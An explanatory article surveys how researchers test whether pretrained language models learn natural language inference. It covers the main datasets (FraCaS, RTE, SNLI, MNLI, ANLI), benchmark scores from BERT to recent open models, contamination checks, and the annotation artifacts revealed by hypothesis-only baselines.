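# Do pretrained language models learn natural language inference, and how is that tested?

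## What natural language inference is and what learning it would mean

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Most versions allow three answers: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. Some papers call the task recognizing textual entailment. Linguists and computer scientists have used it since the 1990s to test whether programs can handle the meaning of sentences. More recently they have used it to test language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting words in large amounts of text. Language models now score high on NLI, but researchers disagree about whether the scores reflect a command of meaning, quirks in the test material, or memorized facts.

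In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" to instruct the people who wrote their dataset. With that caption as the premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption doesn't settle whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. The order of the two sentences matters. If "There are animals outdoors" is the premise and the caption is the hypothesis, the pair is neutral, because the animals could be cows.

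### Logic and the typical reader

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Most NLI datasets use a looser definition, modelled on the one in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the papers of a competition run under a European research network. Under that definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given ordinary knowledge of the language and the world. The inference only has to be very probable. For example, one text in the competition mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers marked the entailment as true, although it doesn't hold in strict logic because he could have been wounded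 in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994.

Entailment judgments can also rely on facts that neither sentence states. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, told annotators to assume, for example, that a country's capital is in that country and that a prime minister is a citizen of the state he or she governs.

Contradiction in this task differs even more from contradiction in logic. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. Both can be true, since they may be about different boats. They contradict each other only if the reader assumes they describe the same event. But Bowman and colleagues point out that if readers always made this assumption, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today".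 They addressed this problem by tying both sentences in each pair to a single photograph.

A program with flawless logic but no knowledge of the world would lose marks on these datasets, so a score doesn't measure logic alone. The program would not infer "Some men are playing a sport" from "A soccer game with multiple males playing", because the males might be boys, but all five people who labelled that pair chose entailment.

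### Four datasets

FraCaS is the oldest and strictest of the standard test sets. A European Union project on computational semantics wrote it in the mid-1990s, on the view that understanding a sentence consists in being able to draw inferences. Experts wrote examples to cover one construction after another. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later converted the collection to machine-readable form and turned its yes/no questions into declarative hypotheses. It has 346 problems, each with one or more premises. Eighty concern quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "few", and 75 concern time. The answer is "yes" to 180, "don't know" to 94 and a plain "no" to only 31. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, say that FraCaS covers many kinds of inference for its size, but object that its examples are invented,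 mostly logical and far too few.

The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, which began with the PASCAL competition, took their material from the news and from software tasks such as question answering. An annotator might start with the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a retrieved passage, "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague", and turn the question and its answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". The first challenge had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half of them true and half false. A second judge checked every pair, and the organisers discarded about a third of the pairs because they were disputed or looked controversial. At first there were only two labels, so a hypothesis counted as false whether the text contradicted it or merely failed to support it. A pilot in the third challenge separated "no" from "unknown",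 and the fourth and fifth challenges adopted three labels. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues repeat an old complaint about RTE, that some of its pairs depend on so much world knowledge that they hardly count as inference from the text.

Neither collection was nearly large enough to train a neural network. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues released one that was, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Its premises are captions from an existing collection of photographs, and about 2,500 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without the photo and had to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people then each chose a label without knowing the writer's. A label became official if at least three of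 the five people chose it, and for about 2% of these pairs no label had a majority.

Captions describe what a camera can see, so they rarely include sentences about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to include such sentences. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Only five of the ten appear in the training portion, so a model can be scored separately on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. The 387 workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, much as the SNLI workers had.

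In both corpora, the writer knew the label before writing the sentence. This method produces hundreds of thousands of pairs quickly and keeps the three labels balanced. It can also introduce annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the wording that reveal the label. For example, writers may often use "no one" or "not" when asked for a false sentence.

### Getting an answer out of a pretrained model

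Pretraining uses none of these labels. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. The GPT models, which OpenAI began to publish the same year, learned to predict the next word from the words before it. Their training adjusts the network to raise log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over every position t in the text. Neither procedure explicitly teaches entailment, and plain text offers only hints of it, such as the phrase "dogs and other animals".

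Researchers get an NLI label from such a model in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they join the premise and hypothesis into one input, add a small output layer that scores each label, and continue training the whole network on labelled pairs, such as the 392,702 in MNLI. Fine-tuning was the usual method with BERT.

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompted models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They wrote each test pair as a multiple-choice question, usually preceded by a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), and took as the model's answer the letter it gave the highest probability of coming next. With no solved examples, the models did poorly on four of the five datasets. A single example raised their accuracy a great deal, and adding more than three or four brought only small further gains. The single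 example probably clarifies the task and the form of answer expected, since one solved pair seems too little to teach a model what entailment is.

A fine-tuned model that succeeds may have learned the task from the hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs rather than from pretraining. Prompting a model without fine-tuning it avoids this problem, but if the model fails, the prompt may be the cause. Chat assistants are harder to interpret even when prompted, because their developers have trained them further on instructions and answers that may include NLI questions. Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no such further training, so their results are more direct evidence of what models learn in pretraining.

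### What the task requires a model to know

Williams and colleagues list word meaning, quantifiers, reference, tense, belief, possibility and ambiguity among the things an NLI system must handle. Three kinds of knowledge recur in the tests researchers have built.

Word relations come first. "Animal" is a hypernym of "dog", that is, a more general word, and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". Antonyms such as "open" and "closed" exclude each other, and so do many words that are not strictly opposites, like "running" and "sitting". Next is sentence structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain exactly the same words, and neither entails the other. The last is the effect of the surrounding sentence on word relations, which is easiest to see with "not":

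| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana owns a dog. | Ana owns an animal. | entailment |
| Ana owns an animal. | Ana owns a dog. | neutral |
| Ana does not own a dog. | Ana does not own an animal. | neutral |
| Ana does not own an animal. | Ana does not own a dog. | entailment |

Every dog is an animal, so "Ana has a dog" entails "Ana has an animal." Here entailment runs from the specific word to the general one. Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Ana does not have an animal" entails "Ana does not have a dog." But "Ana does not have a dog" does not entail "Ana does not have an animal," because she may have a cat. Linguists call a context upward monotone if it preserves the direction of entailment and downward monotone if it reverses it.

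The same reversal applies to added detail. In FraCaS, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail that no delegate finished the report, since one may have finished it late. The reversal can also occur without a negative word. "At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home" does not entail that at most ten spend any time there. "Every animal barked" entails both "Every dog barked", where the subject is more specific, and "Every animal made a noise", where the predicate is more general.

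A model could score well on a test without learning any of this. Suppose it has picked up the rule that a hypothesis follows if it uses a more general word than the premise, and doesn't follow if it uses a more specific one. It would get the first two rows of the table right and the last two wrong. If the test set contains few downward monotone sentences, this mistake will barely lower the model's score.

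### Present, used, and used reliably

"The model knows that dogs are animals" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Learning natural language inference can mean that the pretrained network contains the relevant information. To test this, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract the information from the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes for words and sentences. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the network's own answers depend on it.

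It can also mean that the model uses the information when it answers. To test this, a researcher has to change the model's internal computation. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a vector computed for "dog" with the one computed for another word and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis about the model predicts.

Or it can mean that the model uses the information reliably with words and sentences unlike those in its training data. Only new test items can show this. For example, a model might handle "dog" and "animal" correctly in every short sentence but fail when a relative clause separates them.

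Much of the argument in this field comes from confusing these. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences suggests that a model is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the network contains the information. In the prompting experiments of Madaan and colleagues, the base models' answers without a solved example suggested that they had learned little about inference. With one example, they did far better, so they presumably already had much of what they needed and the first prompt had failed to bring it out.

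### Four explanations of a high score

Researchers have offered four explanations for how a model gets nine out of ten MNLI questions right. All four predict the same score on ordinary test items, but their predictions differ on unusual ones.

The shortcut explanation is that a model scores well by using regularities in the dataset. For example, it may have learned that "not" in a hypothesis usually goes with contradiction, or that a hypothesis made of the premise's own words usually follows from it. Lappin (2026) takes a view of this kind in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. He says accuracy is high on material like the training data and falls on material from elsewhere, which suggests to him that models recognise patterns and do little deeper reasoning. The NLI experiments he cites used BERT and related models, Llama-2 and Mistral. Challenge sets test the shortcut explanation with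 examples where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that relies on the shortcut should do worse on them than one that guesses. Given the premise "Ana does not own an animal" and the hypothesis "Ana does not own a dog", it should answer "contradiction" because of the "not", even though the premise entails the hypothesis, and it should give the same answer to every other pair of that form. If the pattern is in the hypothesis alone, the model should also do well on the original dataset without seeing the premise.

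The training-gap explanation attributes those wrong answers to the training data rather than to an inability to learn the correct rule. If the training pairs almost never include a case where negation reverses an entailment, the simple rule and the correct rule fit them equally well, so training does not favor the correct one. If this explanation is right, adding a modest number of such cases to the training data should correct the failure, even for words that the added examples did not contain. For example, a model that has seen the reversal with dogs and animals should also get it right with roses and flowers. If it succeeds only with dogs and animals, it has learned another shortcut instead of the correct rule.

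The third candidate, proposed mainly for large prompted models, is memory, which covers two biases. Attestation bias is a tendency to answer "entailed" when the model already classes the hypothesis as true, regardless of the premise. One pair in the third RTE challenge has a long premise about an Iranian official at a meeting of the Shanghai Co-operation Organisation, "the fledgling association that binds Russia, China" and other states, and the hypothesis "China is a member of SCO". The label is "yes", and anyone who remembers that China is a member can give that answer without reading the premise. If the premise were "The official visited China", the hypothesis would still be true but would no longer follow. A model that answers from memory should still answer "entailed", and it should also do worse when invented names replace the real ones. Relative frequency bias is a tendency to answer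 "entailed" when the hypothesis uses more common words than the premise. General words are often more common than specific ones, as "dog" is more common than "spaniel", so this bias often gives the right answer in simple affirmative sentences but should fail under "not".

The looser standard of entailment makes reliance on memory harder to test for than reliance on shortcuts. Annotators were supposed to use background facts, so a model that uses them is doing part of the task. A test therefore has to show that the model uses a remembered fact in place of the premise, whereas a person would use it to get from the premise to the hypothesis.

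According to the inference explanation, the model computes, at least in part, how the meanings of the two sentences are related. Its accuracy should then hold up with invented names, rare words, false hypotheses and negated sentences. It may still make errors, but these should increase with the difficulty of the inference, for instance with two negations instead of one, and should depend little on whether the hypothesis is true or its words are common. Because this explanation only requires the model to compute the relation in part, two of the four explanations could be correct about the same model. For example, a model might work out the relation in short sentences and rely on memory in long ones.

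## Benchmark scores from BERT to current large models

Models scored well on SNLI before BERT. *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (2024), whose experiments use SNLI, reports the best NLI result of 2017 as 89.2%. Guessing gives about 33%, because the three labels are equally common. A score near 90% on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model learned about inference in pretraining, since models without BERT's kind of pretraining scored nearly as high.

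### Fine-tuned models

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the combined training pairs of SNLI and MNLI. It scored 91.3% on SNLI, 86.7% on MNLI's "matched" pairs, which come from the kinds of text in MNLI's training data, and 86.4% on its "mismatched" pairs, which come from other kinds. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design that Facebook pretrained on more text, scored 92.6%, 90.8% and 90.6% on the same three sets of pairs.

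Scores have barely changed since. *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) lists the best earlier results as 93.1% on SNLI, from a version of RoBERTa, and 91.7% on mismatched MNLI, from T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters.

Accuracy on SNLI rose only about three points from 2017 to RoBERTa, but the gain was larger on SNLI-Hard, the part of the test set that remains after removing the pairs a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues cite 72.7% on SNLI-Hard for an earlier model, while their RoBERTa scored 84.5% before any training on their new data. The pretrained models therefore improved most on pairs without the easy cues, which is hard to explain if they had only become better at using those cues.

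The small gap between matched and mismatched pairs could mean that what a model learns from travel guides carries over to texts such as the 9/11 report. It could also reflect habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses, which would appear in both parts because the same group wrote them under the same instructions.

### People against models: the making of ANLI

Nie and colleagues doubted that models were as good as their scores suggested, so they built a dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), from examples that models misclassified. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw a premise and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained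 why, and two other people checked the pair, with a third to break a tie.

One premise describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neutral", although the hypothesis follows from the premise. The worker guessed that the word "believed" made the sentence look ambiguous.

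There were three rounds, each with a stronger opponent:

| Round | Model to fool | Premises | Training pairs | Test pairs | Verified model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on round 1 and a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles, RTE | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

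In the second and third rounds, the program picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the oddities of a single model. The training data includes pairs that the model got right, but the test sets contain only verified model errors. The test sets also include pairs from workers who contributed nothing to the training data, which guards against models that merely learn a worker's style.

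BERT scored zero on ANLI's round 1 test because the test consists of pairs it had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6% on round 1, 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3, the last two worse than guessing. When ANLI was added to its training data, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, and its SNLI and MNLI scores did not fall.

The test understates RoBERTa's ability because it is made of that model's mistakes, and workers in round 3 fooled it in fewer than one attempt in ten. XLNet, another pretrained model of the time, scored 48.3% on round 3 against RoBERTa's 44.4%, although it was slightly worse on MNLI, so some of the difficulty was specific to RoBERTa. But some of it came from the inferences themselves. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 pairs from each round by the kind of inference involved, and on average 58% required outside knowledge or additional facts and 27% required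 reasoning about numbers, such as working out an age from two dates.

### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, did little better than guessing on ANLI. It could use only what fitted in its prompt, while fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of labelled pairs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, gives its accuracy on round 1 as 34.6% with no solved example, 32.0% with one and 36.8% with fifty. The seven smaller versions stayed near 33% even with fifty examples. The best fine-tuned model at the time scored 73.8%, about twice GPT-3's best score.

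This made it reasonable in 2020 to think that predicting text teaches a model very little about entailment. Later base models did much better, also without NLI fine-tuning.

### Llama and Mistral base models

Madaan and colleagues tested six large models in 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the two larger Mixtral models. They used SNLI, MNLI, round 3 of ANLI, HANS and αNLI. HANS is a set of constructed sentences. In αNLI, the model sees two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations.

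Without a solved example, these models did poorly on every dataset except αNLI. This exception makes sense because choosing the likelier story is close to what a text predictor already does, whereas "neutral" is a label with a technical meaning that the model has to learn. On the other four datasets, scores began to rise with one solved example and levelled off at around ten.

The best models scored 80 to 90% on some of the datasets. On ANLI, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. Larger models scored higher within each family, even among the three Llama models, which Meta trained on the same amount of text. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one, so a perfect score would not be a sensible target.

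Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two models of Llama's design from scratch to see when the ability appears. The models had 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They were tested during training with four solved examples. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller one still scored at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS when training stopped. Since Meta's own 8-billion-parameter model does better, Madaan and colleagues infer that small models acquire the ability late in pretraining.

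They measured how steady the improvement was with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of checkpoints, and let C be the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher and D the number in which it scored lower. With n checkpoints and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

so that 1 means uninterrupted improvement and 0 means no trend. For accuracy, the larger model had a τ of 0.77 on MNLI, 0.67 on ANLI and 0.64 on SNLI. The smaller model had 0.34 on MNLI and only 0.05 on SNLI, as one would expect of a model that was guessing.

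These curves are some of the best evidence that pretraining itself supplies much of what NLI requires. However, the pretraining mix included "reasoning datasets" along with web pages and code, and some of those datasets may resemble NLI.

### Had the models seen the test?

Public test sets end up on the web, and the web ends up in pretraining data. A model could then score well by recalling the items. Madaan and colleagues checked for this by looking for 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. Each test item x gets a score s(x), the share of its tokens that belong to an 8-gram found in the pretraining data. If an item has 40 tokens and one run of 20 also occurs in a web page, its score is 50%. They then chose a threshold t, treated every item above it as contaminated, and computed

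gain(t) = accuracy on all items − accuracy on items with s(x) ≤ t.

If memorized items were raising the total, accuracy on the clean items would be lower and the gain would be positive.

Madaan and colleagues found virtually no accuracy gain from overlap between the benchmarks and the training data. HANS hardly overlapped with the training data. Large parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI overlapped, but accuracy was the same without the overlapping items, probably because the premises come from public texts that the models could have read without seeing the hypotheses or labels. Nearly every ANLI item shared at least one 8-gram with the training data. The ANLI gain rose sharply at the lowest overlap threshold, but so few items without overlap were left that Madaan and colleagues attributed this to chance.

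The contamination check is good evidence about the 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence about the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored at chance on three of the five datasets and so had no inflated score to detect there. It is only indirect evidence about the released Llama and Mistral models, because the comparison used the two models trained from scratch. The method also misses test items that appear in paraphrased form in the training data.

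### Results from 2025 and 2026

Miralles-González and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to reason in writing before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. For each pair, the model wrote several chains of reasoning, each ending in a label. Answer i received a reward rᵢ, and training raised or lowered its probability according to rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward for the group. If every answer is right, every difference is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. They therefore trained only on pairs from round 3 of ANLI that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had labeled incorrectly.

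The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 66.1% to 72.2% on the round 3 test. Some of this gain may come from practice on ANLI rather than from better reasoning. But the model also gained 5.2 points on SNLI and 3.8 on mismatched MNLI, though this training included no pairs from either. It still scored below the older fine-tuned models on both. Miralles-González and colleagues think this is because the older models learned spurious patterns that happen to help on SNLI and MNLI. The older models may also have learned the annotators' conventions, such as assuming that two captions describe the same scene. Learning these conventions is a legitimate part of the task, but the scores can't distinguish it from learning spurious patterns.

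Small models have improved too. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with only 0.8 billion parameters. It scored 91.6% on SNLI after training on SNLI, and 55.3% on round 3 of ANLI after training on ANLI, eleven points above the 2019 RoBERTa. The model was at chance on every test before fine-tuning, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that all its competence came from fine-tuning. They tested the untuned model without a solved example, and much larger base models also fail under that condition. A model can fail such a test and still have learned something in pretraining that makes fine-tuning work.

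| Model | Method | SNLI | MNLI, mismatched | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI | 91.3 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | Nie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI | 92.6 | 90.6 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | Nie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | the same, plus fact-checking data and ANLI | 92.6 | 90.6 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | Nie and colleagues |
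| Qwen2.5-32B | prompted, no examples | 85.0 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 66.1 | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | after reinforcement learning | 90.2 | 88.1 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | fine-tuned on SNLI, ANLI | 91.0 | – | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 | Boufouss and colleagues |

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, prompted six open models on round 3 of ANLI and reported macro-F1. For each label, this measure combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and then averages the results over the labels. With no examples in the prompt, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5, so models trained to follow instructions can manage the task without them. The best score with examples was 66.8, from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Even these modest open models make some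 of the older evidence look dated. For example, Lappin supports his sceptical view of prompted models with an F1 of 51.77 for Llama-2, though on a different test.

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. Developers seldom report NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3's was the only major release paper to include them. There appear to be no published ANLI or MNLI results for the leading current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 70% from 2024 and the 72% from 2025 are results for particular open models, and the best current models may well score higher.

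### Mathematics and formal logic

Two newer kinds of test use neither captions nor crowd workers. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 31 sentences from the abstracts of a journal on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Three team members each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for every sentence, which gave 279 pairs. They tried to make the inferences immediate and to avoid any that required knowing the mathematics.

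Ten models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 71.0% (Llama-2) and 91.0% (Claude 3). Most did well on contradictions and poorly on neutral pairs. Llama 3, for example, labeled 35.5% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. In one pair, the premise is "In the nilpotent case, this nerve is known to be a Kan complex", and the hypothesis is that the nerve is not known to be one. The pair is neutral because the premise covers only the nilpotent case, which a reader can see without knowing what a nerve is. Models ignored this restriction and answered "contradiction".

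De Paiva and colleagues also checked whether the models could be answering from the hypothesis alone. They replaced every premise with the same irrelevant sentence, "Right adjoints preserve limits", and gave the pairs to four models, which gave the correct answer, "neutral", at least 96% of the time. Consistency was a greater problem. Contradiction is symmetric, but in about a tenth of the contradictory pairs a model's answer changed when the two sentences were swapped. A model that always computed the relation between the two meanings would give the same answer in both orders. These models are now old, however, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

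Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested more recent models on NLI in the strict logical sense, where a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain given the stated premises. They used five of the smaller, cheaper models from several developers, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When asked for only a label, the models averaged 80.0% on FOLIO, which experts wrote, and 65.4% on the hard part of ProverQA, where a proof takes six to nine steps. Writing out their reasoning first did not improve their scores on ProverQA.

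Adding a theorem prover, a program that checks deductions in formal logic, did help. Canoğlu and Qara had each model propose a proof step by step, and used the prover to keep only the valid steps. If the model had answered "uncertain", the prover then tried to finish the proof from the premises and those steps. This raised the ProverQA average to 78.8%. Since the prover could change only "uncertain" answers, the models must often have answered "uncertain" when the correct answer did follow from the premises. Their weakness was partly in combining the steps, which is a separate problem from not understanding the sentences.

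### What a score can show

A benchmark score estimates how often a model will be right on new pairs of the same kind. The estimate has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n pairs. For 72% on the 1,200 pairs of ANLI's third round, this is about 2.5 points either way, so a two-point difference between models is weak evidence that one is better.

A model's score also depends on how the test hypotheses were written. With the same weights and the same three labels, RoBERTa got 90.6% on MNLI examples from types of text it had not seen and 22.1% on round 3 of ANLI. Workers wrote the MNLI hypotheses quickly to fit a given label, but wrote the ANLI hypotheses to fool models like RoBERTa, so neither score measures its true ability at inference.

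A benchmark score does not show how a model reached its answers. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained T0, a model built to follow instructions, on ANLI pairs with various instructions attached. After 512 pairs, its median accuracy on round 1 was 51.4% with instructions that described the task and 50.8% with irrelevant ones. Someone who saw only the first figure might have assumed that the model was following the instructions. Similarly, a model that relies on words shared between the two sentences can score as well as one that works out their meaning.

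## How much can be answered without reading the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that sees the hypothesis but not the premise. It cannot work out whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so if it does better than guessing, the hypotheses must carry information about the labels. Researchers use this baseline to measure how much of a benchmark score a model could get without doing the task.

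### The hypothesis-only baseline

To build a hypothesis-only baseline, a researcher deletes the premise from every training pair, trains a classifier on the remaining hypotheses and labels, and tests it on test-set hypotheses, also without their premises. The researcher then checks whether the classifier beats the majority-class score, which a program would get by always giving the most common label.

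In 2018 two groups reported that a baseline given only the hypothesis did surprisingly well. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched pairs and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, against about 35% for the most common label.

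Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets:

| Dataset | Where the labelled pairs came from | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote hypotheses for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched | workers wrote hypotheses for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
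| MultiNLI, mismatched | workers wrote hypotheses for a given label | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| SciTail | people labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | people labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| Add-one RTE | people labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | people labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | people labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | a program converted another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
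| FrameNet Plus | a program converted another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | a program converted another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only baseline improved most over the majority-class baseline on the two datasets for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. On four other datasets, it always predicted the most common label.

Some of this success has causes other than writing habits. SPR asks about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient". Experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, whatever the premise, so the baseline can use ordinary knowledge of the world. It beat the best published result on SPR, which was 80.6%. In FrameNet Plus, a program made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues sampled the baseline's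 correct answers and found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. The baseline had probably learned in part to spot bad grammar.

Makers of new datasets now often run this check. ANLI leaks less than SNLI, but a hypothesis-only model still gets about half its labels right. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that removing the premise lowered the F1 of two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on its normal test set from about 87 to between 21 and 24. This shows that the models needed the premise, but it is weaker evidence that the dataset has no artifacts, unless the models were first trained on its hypotheses. Always answering "neutral", a sensible reply when the premise is missing, would score about 17 if the labels were balanced.

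### Finding the giveaway words

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word w and each label c:

PMI(w, c) = ln [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is what that share would be if the word and the label were unrelated. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses, 90% of those hypotheses are contradictions, and the three labels are equally common. Then p(w, c) is 0.009, the denominator is 0.01 × 1/3, and the PMI is ln 2.7, or about 1.0. A word with no connection to the label scores 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions scores the maximum, ln 3, or about 1.1.

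The formula does not adjust for how common a word is, so a word that occurs only five times, and happens to occur only in contradictions, gets the maximum score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In a dataset the size of SNLI, this lowers the score of the word in the example only to 0.96, but lowers the score of the word with five occurrences to about 0.03.

The words most strongly associated with each label reflect how workers write quickly to order. The easiest way to write an entailment is to make the premise vaguer, so "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" and "at least" point to entailment. A neutral sentence has to add something plausible that the premise leaves open, so workers add adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" and superlatives such as "favorite", and give reasons and purposes. To write a contradiction, a worker can deny the premise with "nobody" or "no",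 or say that the person in it is asleep, which rules out almost any activity. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Its neutral hypothesis is that she sells them to help provide for her family, and its contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Bowman and colleagues gave their workers an example about two dogs in a field, with "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

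No single word explains much of the baseline's success, since none of the five strongest contradiction words in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Length also helps predict the label, as about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for short phrases and found that 96.4% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "in this picture" were entailments. A classifier that saw only such phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText. The baseline therefore relies on many patterns that each contribute a little, so its success is hard to remove by banning a few words.

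### Easy and hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues created SNLI-Hard by removing the test pairs that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise. They called the removed pairs "easy" and the rest "hard", and split MultiNLI in the same way. They then tested three models, all from before BERT. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

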